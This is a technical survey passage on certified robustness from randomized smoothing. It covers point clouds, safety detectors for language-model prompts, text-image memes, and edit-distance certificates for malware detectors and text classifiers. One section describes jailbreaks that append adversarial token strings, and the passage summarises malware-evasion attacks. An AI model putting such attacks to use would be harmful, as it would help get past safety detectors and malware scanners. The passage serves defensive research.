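*PointGuard* (2021) classifies many random subsets of k points and takes a majority vote. Let the original cloud have n points and the changed one n′, with s points in common. Subsets that contain a point the attacker moved or removed can come only from the original, so the worst base classifier gives the top label to these first. Each remaining subset is C(n, k)/C(n′, k) times as likely from the changed cloud as from the original. The top label's share is therefore at least

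[C(n, k)/C(n′, k)] × [p − 1 + C(s, k)/C(n, k)].

For a cloud of 2,000 points with k = 16, certifying against 30 moved points requires a vote of about 72%, compared with 64% for 30 added points and 61% for 30 removed points. Moving a point is the hardest case because it amounts to removing one point and adding another.

On ModelNet40, a collection of object models, *PointGuard* reached a certified accuracy of 69.7% with k = 16 against an attacker who could modify 30 points in any way. Ordinary randomized smoothing certified nothing in that setting, and an attack reduced an unprotected network's accuracy to zero. Moving a single point far enough exceeds the radius that Gaussian smoothing certifies, but *PointGuard* counts it as one changed point regardless of distance.

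### Prompts to language models

Attackers often get a language model to answer a harmful request by adding a string of odd-looking tokens (words or parts of words). Chen and colleagues built a strong attack of this kind, with 20 added tokens, and tested it on three models. Four defences without randomness blocked at most 2% of the attacks, while three that randomly alter the prompt blocked between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues do not trust the higher figures, because random changes may make the attacker's search harder without removing the vulnerabilities, so they computed certificates for the random defences.

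They describe the sorting method as a knapsack problem. Each possible random copy of the prompt is an item, whose weight is its probability from the original prompt and whose value is its probability from the changed one. The worst base classifier selects items with a total weight of p and the smallest possible total value. If it can split items, selecting them in order of the ratio is optimal, as before. A base classifier that only answers yes or no cannot split items, which can make the bound slightly stronger but much harder to compute. All the certificates they report allow splitting.

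They certified safety detectors, which label a prompt harmful or safe, on 50 harmful requests. With a detector based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a mechanism that replaces 10% of the tokens, the average certificate covered 2.02 changed tokens. Masking tokens instead of replacing them gave an average of 2.00. These figures depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector calls a prompt harmful if the base detector does so for just 0.0046% of the random copies, or about one in 22,000.

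The threshold has to be that low because the mechanism leaves most tokens unchanged. If it masks 10% of them, it hides both of two changed tokens in only 1% of the copies. A detector that flags nearly every copy of the original is therefore guaranteed to flag at least about 1% of the copies of the changed prompt, which is far below a majority but still above the threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero in the six cases they checked. A low threshold risks false alarms. They set theirs using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. Each certificate also required a million random copies.

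A much larger radius may not be desirable for short prompts, because removing more tokens may change the correct label. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens an attacker could remove from each request without removing its harmful meaning, and the average was 2.12.

For attacks that add tokens at the end, they kept the first ten tokens of the prompt fixed, added padding at the end and smoothed the rest. With a detector based on Llama-3-8B and a replacement rate of 25%, the average certificate was 6.41 tokens. It covers replacements within the padded region, so it does not guarantee that the detector withstands any six tokens appended to any prompt.

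### Text and images together

Some models read a prompt together with an image, and an attacker may change both. Separate certificates for the text and the image do not cover changes to both at once. Suppose the top label has 90% of the vote, the mechanism hides each word with probability 0.9, and the image gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Changing three words can reduce the label's share to 63%, and changing the image by a distance of σ can reduce it to 61%. The label keeps its majority after either change alone, but the two together can reduce its share to 39%.

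*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles inputs that combine text and an image by multiplying the likelihood ratios for the two parts and sorting the random copies by the product. Because the Gaussian part varies continuously, there are no ties to split, and a computer can find the exact cut-off by searching for a single number.

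They tested the method on memes whose text and image each passed a safety detector separately but failed it together. Certifying both at once weakened the certificates only slightly when the attacker could do no more than append tokens. The average text certificate was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 when only the text could change. The average image radius, with one appended token allowed, was 3.76, compared with 3.99 for the image alone. These averages cover only the roughly 100 memes that at least one of the methods could certify, and they use the same very low threshold as Chen and colleagues. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the prompt, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens. Each meme took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

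### One inserted word

Delattre and colleagues deal with prompts of different lengths by filling them up to a fixed length with blanks. Appending a word then changes one blank into a word, which is a Hamming distance of 1. This does not help if the attacker inserts the word earlier. Take the sentence

"the plot is slow but the acting is superb"

and add "honestly" at the front. Every word moves along by one place, so all ten positions differ. A mechanism that masks 90% of the words hides all ten in only 35% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote could not certify this one harmless insertion.

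*Text-CRS* (2023) uses a separate mechanism and certificate for each of four operations: swapping synonyms, reordering words, inserting words and deleting words. For synonyms, it arranges a word's alternatives on a scale by similarity and replaces the word with one chosen at random from that scale. The certificate covers any set of synonym swaps whose total distance along these scales stays within a radius. This is useful against the many attacks that use only synonyms to try to preserve a text's meaning.

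A certificate for an edit distance of 1 has to cover every possible one-word change. The *Text-CRS* certificate does not, because replacing "good" with "dreadful" is one edit, but "dreadful" is not on the scale. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the edit-distance radius implied by *Text-CRS* is zero for any text of more than two words.

### Why sorting fails for sequences

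*PointGuard* handles added points because a set has no positions to shift. A similar mechanism for text would delete random words and close the gaps, so a copy without "honestly" would show no sign that the word had been there. But the sorting method then becomes impractical, because different deletions can produce the same copy.

If random deletion leaves only "the is" from the nine-word sentence above, the two words could have come from three pairs of positions. Let p_del be the probability of deleting each word. The probability of getting "the is" is then 3(1 − p_del)²p_del⁷. If the attacker removes the first "is" from the sentence, two pairs remain, and the probability becomes 2(1 − p_del)²p_del⁶. The ratio of the original probability to the new one is 1.5p_del. If the attacker removes the second "is" instead, only one pair remains and the ratio is 3p_del.

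With masking, the ratios depend only on how many words the attacker changes. Here they depend on which words the sentence contains, where they repeat and which one the attacker removes. The user would have to count the ways of producing each possible copy, and there can be up to 512 copies for nine words and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand. The user would also have to repeat the count for every sentence in the neighbourhood. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about half a million ways to insert one word into a nine-word sentence. Huang and colleagues call the Neyman–Pearson approach intractable for this problem, and in *RS-Del* they base their proof on the longest common subsequence of the two inputs instead.

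## How can deleting tokens at random certify against insertions and substitutions?

RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes a random copy of a sequence by deleting each element independently with probability p_del and closing the gaps. With p_del = 0.9, a 200-word review shrinks to 20 words on average, still in their original order. An element can be a word, a byte or a machine instruction, and the certificate counts edits in the same unit.

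The mechanism never inserts or substitutes anything, yet its certificate covers attackers who do both.

### Why deletion is enough

If an attacker inserts a word, deleting it restores the original text. If the attacker replaces a word, deleting the old word from the original and the new word from the altered text leaves two identical sequences. Any two sequences a few edits apart can be cut down to the same shorter sequences in this way, and when the deletion rate is high, most random copies of either one could also have come from the other.

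Take two four-word texts:

x = "truly a good film"
x̄ = "a good film overall"

Every position holds a different word, so their Hamming distance is 4. But both contain "a good film", and with p_del = 0.9 they produce these copies:

| Copy | Probability from x | Probability from x̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.6561 | 0.6561 |
| One shared word (three possible copies) | 0.2187 | 0.2187 |
| Two shared words (three possible copies) | 0.0243 | 0.0243 |
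| "a good film" | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Any copy with "truly" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Any copy with "overall" | 0 | 0.1 |

The two texts share 90% of their copies, with exactly the same probabilities. If the base classifier labels 95% of the copies of x "positive", at most 10 of those 95 points can come from copies with "truly". The other 85 come from shared copies, so at least 85% of the copies of x̄ are also "positive". (Two thirds of the copies are empty here, so nobody would use this deletion rate on such short texts. The arithmetic is the same for long ones.)

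Random deletion removes the attacker's word nine times out of ten, leaving a copy that the original text could also have produced. Random insertion would work badly because the original text could produce a copy containing the attacker's word only if the mechanism picked that word from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 and put it in the right place. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that the mechanism has to be able to change the length of its input, because sequences within a given edit distance can have different lengths.

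### Matching the deletions

The general proof uses z*, a longest common subsequence of x and x̄. This is a longest sequence that can be obtained from both by deleting elements, such as "a good film" above. Let μ be the share of the copies of x that get the top label, and let |x| be the length of x. The aim is to find the smallest share the same label could have among the copies of x̄.

1. Mark one place where z* occurs in x and one where it occurs in x̄.
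2. Pair up the deletions. Keeping, say, only the second and third elements of z* gives the same copy from either sequence, so the base classifier gives it the same label.
3. Compare the probabilities. If a copy keeps k elements, the mechanism has deleted |x| − k elements of x or |x̄| − k elements of x̄. The deletion from x̄ is therefore p_del^(|x̄| − |x|) times as likely as its partner from x, whatever k is.
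4. Count the votes that come from paired deletions. A deletion of x has a partner if it removes every element outside z*, which happens with probability p_del^(|x| − |z*|). In the worst case, all the other copies of x had the top label. The paired deletions then account for a share of at least μ − 1 + p_del^(|x| − |z*|).
5. Multiply this share by the ratio from step 3, and assume that the top label gets no votes at all from copies of x̄ that keep an element outside z*.

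The top label's share at x̄ is therefore at least

p_del^(|x̄| − |x|) × (μ − 1 + p_del^(|x| − |z*|)).

In the example, the lengths are equal and one word of x lies outside z*, so the bound is 0.95 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.85, as before.

The proof pairs sets of positions, so it doesn't require computing the total probability of any copy, the step that made the Neyman–Pearson approach impractical here. The proof leaves out any other ways x̄ can produce the same copy, which can only lower the bound. The argument would work with any common subsequence, but a longer one leaves fewer elements outside it and so gives a better bound.

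The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the elements that the two sequences do not share. Let a be the number of elements of x outside z*, and b the number of elements of x̄ outside it. The bound then becomes

p_delᵇ × (1 − (1 − μ)/p_delᵃ).

Random deletion removes all b unshared elements of x̄ with probability p_delᵇ. Among the copies where this happens, the share with a wrong label is at most (1 − μ)/p_delᵃ, because in the worst case all of the base classifier's wrong labels fall on copies that both sequences can produce. The resulting lower bound on the probability of the correct label for x̄ falls as either a or b grows.

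### From one altered sequence to all of them

A certificate of radius r must hold for every sequence within r edits. There can be too many to check one by one. Huang and colleagues count more than 10³⁰⁸ files within 128 byte edits of any given file. But the bound depends only on a and b, so it is enough to find their worst possible values.

Deleting an element from x adds at most 1 to a, and inserting one adds at most 1 to b. A substitution can add 1 to both, because the old element now appears only in x and the new one only in x̄. After r edits of any kind, neither a nor b can exceed r, and r substitutions can bring both to r. The top label's share everywhere within Levenshtein distance r is therefore at least

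μ − 1 + p_delʳ.

With two classes, the label is safe while this is at least one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(3/2 − μ) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With p_del = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the logarithms give 6.39, so the radius is 6. The vote needed rises with the radius:

| Radius at p_del = 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
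| Vote needed | 60% | 69% | 77.1% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 96.9% |

*RS-Del* writes the bound as an exact function of the number of edits of each type, but these counts can make a and b too large. For example, two substitutions turn "good film" into "film good", so the formula sets a and b to 2. The two texts have one word in common, so both values should be 1. This error is harmless because the true share can only be higher than the formula allows.

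This is the same condition as for a mechanism that masks each word independently with the same probability. Masking certifies only against substitutions, so at equal votes random deletion also covers insertions and deletions at the same radius. For example, masking at a rate of 0.9 cannot certify against inserting "honestly" at the front of "the plot is slow but the acting is superb". With random deletion at the same rate, a label with 95% of the vote keeps at least 85.5% after this insertion.

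Huang and colleagues prove that deletion is slightly better than masking a fixed number of elements. Masking exactly 90 of 100 words hides all five changed words with probability 0.584, while deleting each word independently with probability 0.9 removes all five with probability 0.590. The difference becomes negligible in files with many thousands of bytes. Only experiments can show whether the base classifier is as accurate on shortened copies as on masked ones.

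As with Gaussian noise, the user estimates μ by sampling and uses the lower confidence limit for μ in the formula. A lower μ always gives a smaller radius, so the certificate holds with the same confidence as the limit.

### Restricting the edits

Some attackers can make only certain edits. A malware author may be able to add bytes to a program but not remove any without breaking it. The same bound gives a separate radius for each case:

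| How the other sequences are made from x | Certified radius | μ = 0.99, p_del = 0.9 | μ = 0.8, p_del = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | ⌊log(2 − 2μ) / log p_del⌋ | 37 | 8 |
| Insertions only | ⌊log(1/(2μ)) / log p_del⌋ | 6 | 4 |
| Insertions and deletions | ⌊log(1/(2μ)) / log p_del⌋ | 6 | 4 |
| Substitutions, alone or with other edits | ⌊log(3/2 − μ) / log p_del⌋ | 6 | 3 |

Deletions from x are by far the easiest edits to certify when the vote is high. If x̄ is x with some elements removed, every copy of x̄ is also a possible copy of x, so the vote at x already reflects how the base classifier treats it. The only danger is that the few wrong votes become more common. With μ = 0.99 and 37 deletions, each paired copy becomes about 49 times as likely, so the share of wrong votes grows from 1% to at most 49%.

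An inserted element creates copies that x could not have produced. The vote at x gives no information about their labels, so all of them must be counted as wrong in the bound. An insertion therefore lowers the bound more than a deletion does, even when the vote at x is unanimous.

A single substitution both creates copies with an unknown label and removes copies of x that may have supplied correct votes. For the text "truly a good film" and a vote of 95%, the correct label keeps at least 94.4% of the vote after deleting "truly", 85.5% after inserting a word and 85% after replacing a word. The gap between insertion and substitution is small here because there are few wrong votes to concentrate. It widens as the vote falls, which is why the two radii differ at μ = 0.8 but not at μ = 0.99.

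When an attacker can insert and delete but not substitute, replacing a word takes two edits. The worst case for r edits is then r insertions, so the certified radius is the same as for insertions alone.

### Which way the edits run

The table above describes sequences made from x. An attacker's edits may run the other way, and for insertions and deletions the difference matters.

A user who receives a possibly altered file x wants to know whether the original would have had the same label. If the attacker can only insert bytes, the original is x with some bytes removed, so the user needs the radius for deletions from x, which is 37 in the example. A researcher who starts with a clean file x and wants to know how many bytes can be inserted without changing its label needs the radius for insertions into x, which is only 6.

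The papers define the neighbourhood of x in opposite directions. *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED*, its 2024 extension to text by Huang and colleagues, define it as all sequences that could have been edited into x, so their "insertion" certificate is the one with radius 37. *AdaptDel* defines it as all sequences that can be reached from x, so there an insertion certificate would have radius 6. *RS-Del* also uses this second direction in an appendix on malware, where it describes the files an attacker could make from x. Zargarbashi and colleagues state the general rule that the defender must certify the reverse of the edits an attacker can make, so protection against insertions requires a certificate for deletions.

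A received file can be safe against 37 insertions when a clean one is safe against only 6. These limits are consistent because an attacker who changes the label cannot obtain a certificate for the new label that includes the original text. Suppose a clean text has the label "spam" with 99% of the vote, and an attacker inserts 20 words. The share for "spam" could fall to 0.99 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the attack may well change the label to "not spam". But "not spam" then has at most 88% of the vote, and at 88% the certificate for the received text covers only 13 inserted words. The original text is 20 insertions away, so the certificate does not include it.

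The direction makes no difference for Levenshtein distance, because a deletion undoes an insertion, a substitution undoes a substitution, and the number of edits stays the same. The same is true when the attacker can only substitute, or can both insert and delete freely. The direction can matter only when a paper allows insertions or deletions but not both. Even then, the formula is the same in both directions if substitutions are allowed.

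### The ceiling on the radius

The Gaussian radius grows without limit as the vote approaches 100%. The Levenshtein radius does not. Even if μ = 1, the condition requires p_delʳ to be at least one half, so r cannot exceed log(1/2)/log p_del:

| Deletion rate p_del | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of elements kept | 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
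| Largest possible radius | 6 | 13 | 22 | 68 | 138 | 692 |

The reason is the same as for masking. At p_del = 0.9, more than half of the copies contain at least one of 7 inserted or replacement words, and we can't tell from the votes on the original text how the base classifier would label those copies.

A better base classifier therefore cannot raise the ceiling on the radius. The ceiling is roughly 0.69 divided by the share of elements kept, so the user has to delete more to raise it. To certify changes to 10% of the words in a text, the copies can keep only about seven words on average, however long the text is. For 1%, they can keep about 69. Copies of long inputs still contain many elements after heavy deletion, but the radius gained is small compared with the input's length.

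A few thousand samples can bring the certified radius close to its maximum. If 4,000 copies all get the same label, the lower limit on μ at α = 0.05 is 0.99925. With p_del = 0.995, that certifies a radius of 137 edits. The maximum is 138, so more copies could add at most one edit.

The ceiling does not apply to sequences made only by deleting tokens from x. If the vote at x were exactly unanimous, every such sequence would have a unanimous vote too, so the radius would be unlimited. In practice, sampling limits the radius, and the same 4,000 unanimous copies at p_del = 0.9 certify 61 deletions.

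### Unequal thresholds

Attackers almost always want a malicious file to pass as harmless, not the reverse. Huang and colleagues therefore let the user favour one class by subtracting a different threshold from each label's share before picking the larger result. If the two thresholds add up to 1, a file is classified as malicious when at least a share η of its copies get that label, where η is the malicious label's threshold. Setting η = 0.5 gives the ordinary majority vote.

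The "malicious" label now survives as long as its share stays at or above η, so its radius is

r = ⌊log(1 + η − μ) / log p_del⌋,

with a ceiling of log η / log p_del. A "benign" label has to keep a share of more than 1 − η, so its ceiling is log(1 − η) / log p_del. With p_del = 0.995, lowering η has this effect:

| Share of copies needed to call a file malicious | Ceiling for malicious files | Ceiling for benign files |
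|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 138 |
| 25% | 276 | 57 |
| 10% | 459 | 21 |
| 5% | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 918 | 2 |

A low threshold increases the risk of false alarms, as it does in Chen and colleagues' safety detectors. At η = 0.01, a harmless file counts as malicious if the base classifier flags one copy in a hundred, so the base classifier needs a very strict cut-off of its own for flagging a copy. Huang and colleagues adjust this cut-off to keep false alarms constant. This tends to lower μ for malicious files too, and their radius then falls below the ceiling.

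The paper's table of radii also contains an error that appears at low thresholds. For an attacker who can insert and delete but not substitute, *RS-Del* gives a radius of ⌊log(η/μ) / log p_del⌋ for the malicious label. This assumes that insertions into x are the worst case, which is true only if η is at least 1 − μ. Suppose p_del = 0.9, η = 0.05 and μ = 0.9. The formula gives a radius of 27. But a copy leaves out all of any given 22 elements with probability 0.098, and if those elements occur nowhere else in the file, the 10% of copies that vote wrongly may include every such copy. Deleting the 22 elements would then leave the "malicious" label with no votes. The correct radius is the smaller of the radii for insertions alone and deletions alone, which is 21 here. The Levenshtein formula does not have this problem, and none of the formulas do when the thresholds are equal.

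### More than two classes

With several classes, a label can win without a majority. The radius above remains valid, but it is needlessly small because it ignores the runner-up's share, as the simple Gaussian formula does. *CERT-ED* uses that share, written μ′.

The argument is the mirror image of the earlier one. After r substitutions, a rival keeps at most the votes it had and gains at most every copy that contains a new element. Its share is therefore at most μ′ + 1 − p_delʳ, while the top label's share is at least μ − 1 + p_delʳ. The top label still wins if the second figure is larger than the first, which gives

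r = ⌊log((2 + μ′ − μ)/2) / log p_del⌋.

Suppose p_del = 0.9, the top label has 80% of the vote and the runner-up has 5%. The formula for two classes gives a radius of 3, and the new one gives 4. Four substitutions could reduce the top label's share to 45.6%, but no rival could exceed 39.4%. A fifth could reduce the top label's share to 39.0% and raise a rival's to 46.0%.

The gain is larger for some restricted edits. With the same votes, the radius for sequences made by deleting from x rises from 8 to 13, and the radius for insertions rises from 4 to 5. The two formulas agree when the runner-up has all the remaining votes, so there is no gain with two classes. The maximum certifiable radius also stays the same, because with a unanimous vote the runner-up's share is zero and the condition is again that p_delʳ exceeds one half.

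The user now needs a lower limit on μ and an upper limit on μ′ that both hold at once. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues split the failure rate α equally between the two limits. They compute an upper limit for every rival class and use the highest. This needs no further correction for the number of classes, because the highest limit is too low only if the limit for the true runner-up is too low.

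### How much larger could the radius be?

Huang and colleagues say their bound is loose and that it is unclear how to derive a tight one that can be computed in reasonable time. The answer depends on the kind of sequence.

For ordinary text, this certificate can hardly be improved. Suppose an attacker replaces r words that each occur only once in a text with r words that do not occur in it. Any copy that contains an old word must come from the original, and any copy that contains a new word must come from the altered text. All other copies are equally likely to come from either. A base classifier can therefore give the top label to every copy with an old word and to no copy with a new one. The label's share then falls to μ − 1 + p_delʳ, with a negligible rounding error because the classifier must give each copy a single label. Most texts of a few hundred words contain far more than six words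 that occur only once, so no certificate based only on the vote and the deletion rate could give them a larger Levenshtein radius at p_del = 0.9.

Bytes are different because a byte has only 256 possible values, and each usually occurs many times in a file. Suppose a program contains a block of 1,000 zeros as padding, and the attacker adds one more. The mechanism produces almost the same distribution of copies from both files, because they differ only slightly in how many zeros survive. At p_del = 0.9, the share of copies given any label changes by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The bound allows for a fall of up to 10 points because it assumes the classifier could detect the change in every copy where the extra zero survives.

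A better certificate for files would have to use such repetition while covering every possible edit, including the substitution of a rare byte elsewhere. This leads to the same counting problem that rules out the sorting method. *AdaptDel* instead treats deletions as items in a knapsack problem, so that the deletion rate can vary with the input. When the rate is fixed, its bound matches that of *RS-Del* except for a term typically below 10⁻⁷, so the gap for repetitive files remains.

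## How large are edit-distance certificates on malware and text?

On Windows programs, random deletion can certify a typical file against any 137 byte edits, about 0.06% of the file, while accuracy falls by two or three percentage points. On text, a typical certificate covers between two and eight words.

### A detector that reads raw bytes

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on MalConv, a neural network that labels a program malicious or benign from its raw bytes, without running it. MalConv represents each byte as eight numbers, scans the file in windows of 500 bytes, and bases its decision on the strongest response to each of 128 learned patterns. Random deletion cannot be combined with detectors that monitor a running program, because a program with most of its bytes missing would not run.

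The malware experiments used two collections of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 has about 70,000 files, with malware from a public repository and harmless programs from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages. VTFeed has about 278,000 files that people submitted over two weeks in 2020 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. A VTFeed file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. VTFeed leaves out files flagged by 1 to 39 products, which probably include the hardest cases.

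Huang and colleagues trained the base classifier on randomly shortened copies of files, each at least 500 bytes long. They then adjusted its cut-off so that the smoothed classifier flagged 0.5% of harmless files as malware. For each file, they used 1,000 copies to pick the label and 4,000 to certify it, with a failure rate of 5%, much looser than the 0.1% typical for images.

### Radii on programs

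| Dataset | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius | Median radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 | 0.005% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.009% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.026% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 0.056% |
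| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 | 0.012% |

The median radius is always at or just below the maximum that the deletion rate allows. For at least half of the files, nearly all the copies get the same label, so a more confident model would barely raise the median.

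The median includes files that the model labels wrongly. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, the smoothed classifier fails to label 16% of files correctly, yet its median radius is within 4 bytes of the maximum. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy is 91% at a radius of 128 bytes.

The median Sleipnir2 file has about 250,000 bytes, and a copy keeps about 1,250 of them at the 99.5% deletion rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model still works because some useful signals survive, such as the file's size and how often each byte value occurs, and because signs of malware may appear in several places. At 99.9%, a copy keeps only about 250 bytes, half the minimum that the base classifier saw in training, which may explain part of the sharp fall in accuracy.

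The drop in overall accuracy also understates the increase in missed malware. MalConv misses 1.8% of the malware in Sleipnir2 without smoothing and 6.8% with smoothing at a deletion rate of 99.5%. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, so all of the lost accuracy comes from undetected malware.

Results are worse on VTFeed. Accuracy falls by 7 points at a deletion rate of 97% and by 12 points at 99%, where it falls by less than one point on Sleipnir2. The paper's text gives the largest loss on VTFeed as 7 points, but its table shows 12. VTFeed's terms of use barred the group from putting the files on its computing cluster, so it tested no rates above 99%. The 137-byte certificate therefore comes only from Sleipnir2, where deletion does little harm to accuracy.

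### Larger certificates for malicious files

Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of lowering the share of copies that must vote "malicious", using a deletion rate of 99.5% and keeping false alarms at 0.5%:

| Share of votes needed | Median radius, malicious files | Largest possible | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 138 | 137 |
| 10% | 455 | 459 | 20 |
| 5% | 578 | 597 | 10 |
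| 1% | 582 | 918 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 506 | 1,057 | 0 |

The share of missed malware stayed near 7% throughout, so the gain came with no loss of accuracy, only the loss of certificates for harmless files. The gain stops at a threshold of about 5%. Below that, the stricter cut-off for flagging a copy keeps the radius well short of the ceiling.

They also tried deleting whole machine instructions. A disassembler, which translates bytes back into instructions, first groups the code's bytes so that a three-byte instruction becomes a single element. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was again 137, but each edit could now replace an entire instruction.

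This probably helps less than it seems to. The median radius was 0.059% of the sequence counted in instructions and 0.056% counted in bytes, so the sequences can hardly have become shorter. Most elements must still have been single bytes from headers, data and padding. An inserted byte can also change how the disassembler reads the instructions after it, so one byte edit can count as several instruction edits.

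### Deletion compared with masking

Huang and colleagues compared RS-Del with Levine and Feizi's masking method on Sleipnir2, for attackers who can only substitute bytes. When the deletion and masking rates were equal, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius.

The formulas give deletion only a negligible advantage on files this long, so the difference must come mainly from the base classifiers. A heavily masked file is almost entirely mask symbols, which dominated the training signal. Even after a correction for this, the masked model learned more slowly and ended with a higher error. Each pass through the training data also took about five times as long, because masking, unlike deletion, doesn't shorten the files.

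### Attacks on the smoothed malware detector

The certificate may understate how well the model resists real attackers, who have to keep their programs working. Huang and colleagues therefore ran five published attacks, one of them in two versions, with no limit on the number of edits. They used a deletion rate of 97%, so the largest possible certificate covered 22 bytes. The table gives the share of detected malware files that each attack managed to disguise:

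| Attack | What it changes | Median edits | Sleipnir2: unsmoothed | Sleipnir2: RS-Del | VTFeed: unsmoothed | VTFeed: RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Unimportant header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| HDOS | An obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disp, using scores only | Moves code to a new section | 17 KB | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Disp, using gradients | Moves code to a new section | 17 KB | 74% | 57% | 94% | 75% |
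| Slack, using gradients | Overwrites unused space | 35 KB | 58% | 85% | 96% | 44% |
| GAMMA | Adds sections from harmless files | 2.1 MB | 99% | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Only HField makes changes small enough to fall within the 22-byte limit, so the results for the larger attacks are purely empirical. HField rarely succeeded even against the unprotected model. Smoothing reduced the success of Disp on both datasets, but it made Slack more successful on Sleipnir2 and GAMMA more successful on VTFeed.

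A second experiment shows that smoothing did not really help against GAMMA on Sleipnir2 either. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on files that the attacks had optimized against the unsmoothed model. Disp and Slack succeeded less than 3% of the time, but GAMMA succeeded on 99.6% of Sleipnir2 files and all VTFeed files. An attacker could use these files, so the 54% in the table is an underestimate. GAMMA typically adds harmless content several times the size of the original program, so most of the bytes that survive deletion are harmless too.

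Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) ran an independent test in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, combining several attacks against 500 malware files from another collection. MalConv detected 66% of the altered files with random deletion and 33% without it. For two other networks, deletion lowered the detection rate from 81% to 67% and from 31% to 29%. But Gibert and colleagues give the deletion rate as 3%, which is too low to certify even one edit. They attribute this setting to Huang and colleagues, who used at least 90%, so Gibert and colleagues may have confused the share deleted with the share kept. If they did delete only 3%, their results are weak evidence of how RS-Del performs at the rates that produce certificates.

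### Voting on chunks of a file

Malware authors usually overwrite or insert long unbroken runs of bytes, since scattered changes tend to break the program. Another group of defences uses this pattern. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted MalConv to classify separate chunks of a file and combine the results. A similar method by Gibert and colleagues divides a file into chunks of, for example, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote.

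A file of 250,000 bytes has 489 such chunks. An attacker who overwrites one run of 25,000 bytes changes at most 50 of them. Each changed chunk can switch its vote from "malicious" to "benign", which reduces the lead by two, so the "malicious" label is safe if it leads by at least 100 votes, as in a vote of 295 to 194. The detector can classify every chunk, so the certificate needs no sampling and has no chance of error.

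Inserted content is harder to handle because it shifts later bytes into different chunks. Gibert and colleagues therefore pad the header and each section of the program with zeros, so that each starts a new chunk. A payload placed between two sections then adds chunks without disturbing the existing ones, and reduces the lead by only about one vote per added chunk.

With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, accuracy on unaltered files was 96%. Certified accuracy was 93% against an attacker who overwrites one run of up to 10% of the file, and 86% against one who inserts a payload half as long as the file. These changes are more than a hundred times larger than RS-Del's typical radius. Under the combined attack, the detector caught 85% of the altered files, and the certificate guaranteed detection of 82%.

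The two kinds of certificate cover different attacks. A single byte inserted at the start of a section shifts every later byte in that section, which can change all of its chunks. RS-Del counts the insertion as one edit wherever it occurs. Scattered substitutions also weaken the chunk vote quickly. In the 489-chunk file, changing one byte in each of 245 chunks could reverse even a unanimous vote. The chunk certificate also cannot cover a payload as large as the original file, because the new chunks could outvote the old ones. GAMMA's payloads in the tests by Huang and colleagues were much larger than the original files.

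More recent work has applied smoothing to features extracted from a program. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each file by 2,381 numbers, such as byte counts and header fields, and divide these into groups of about 50. To make each random copy, they remove 20% of the groups and add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining numbers. They derive what they call a formal certificate from a majority vote over 50 copies.

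These settings add too little noise for the vote alone to guarantee the label. If an attacker changes one number, noise leaves the new value unchanged in about 72% of the copies, and the original file could not have produced those copies. Even a unanimous vote on the original file would therefore not protect the label, as with masking at low rates. A certificate on features would also not translate directly into byte edits, because one edit can change many features.

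### Radii on text

CERT-ED randomly deletes whole words from text. Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the base classifier and trained it on shortened texts. They compared CERT-ED with the masking method RanMASK, using the same model for both. As with malware, they used 1,000 copies to predict, 4,000 to certify and a failure rate of 5%.

They tested deletion and masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, and highlighted these results:

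| Dataset | Task | Average words | Rate | Accuracy: unsmoothed | Accuracy: CERT-ED | Accuracy: RanMASK | Median radius: CERT-ED | Median radius: RanMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | News topic | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | Opinion in film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 86.9% | 2 | 2 |
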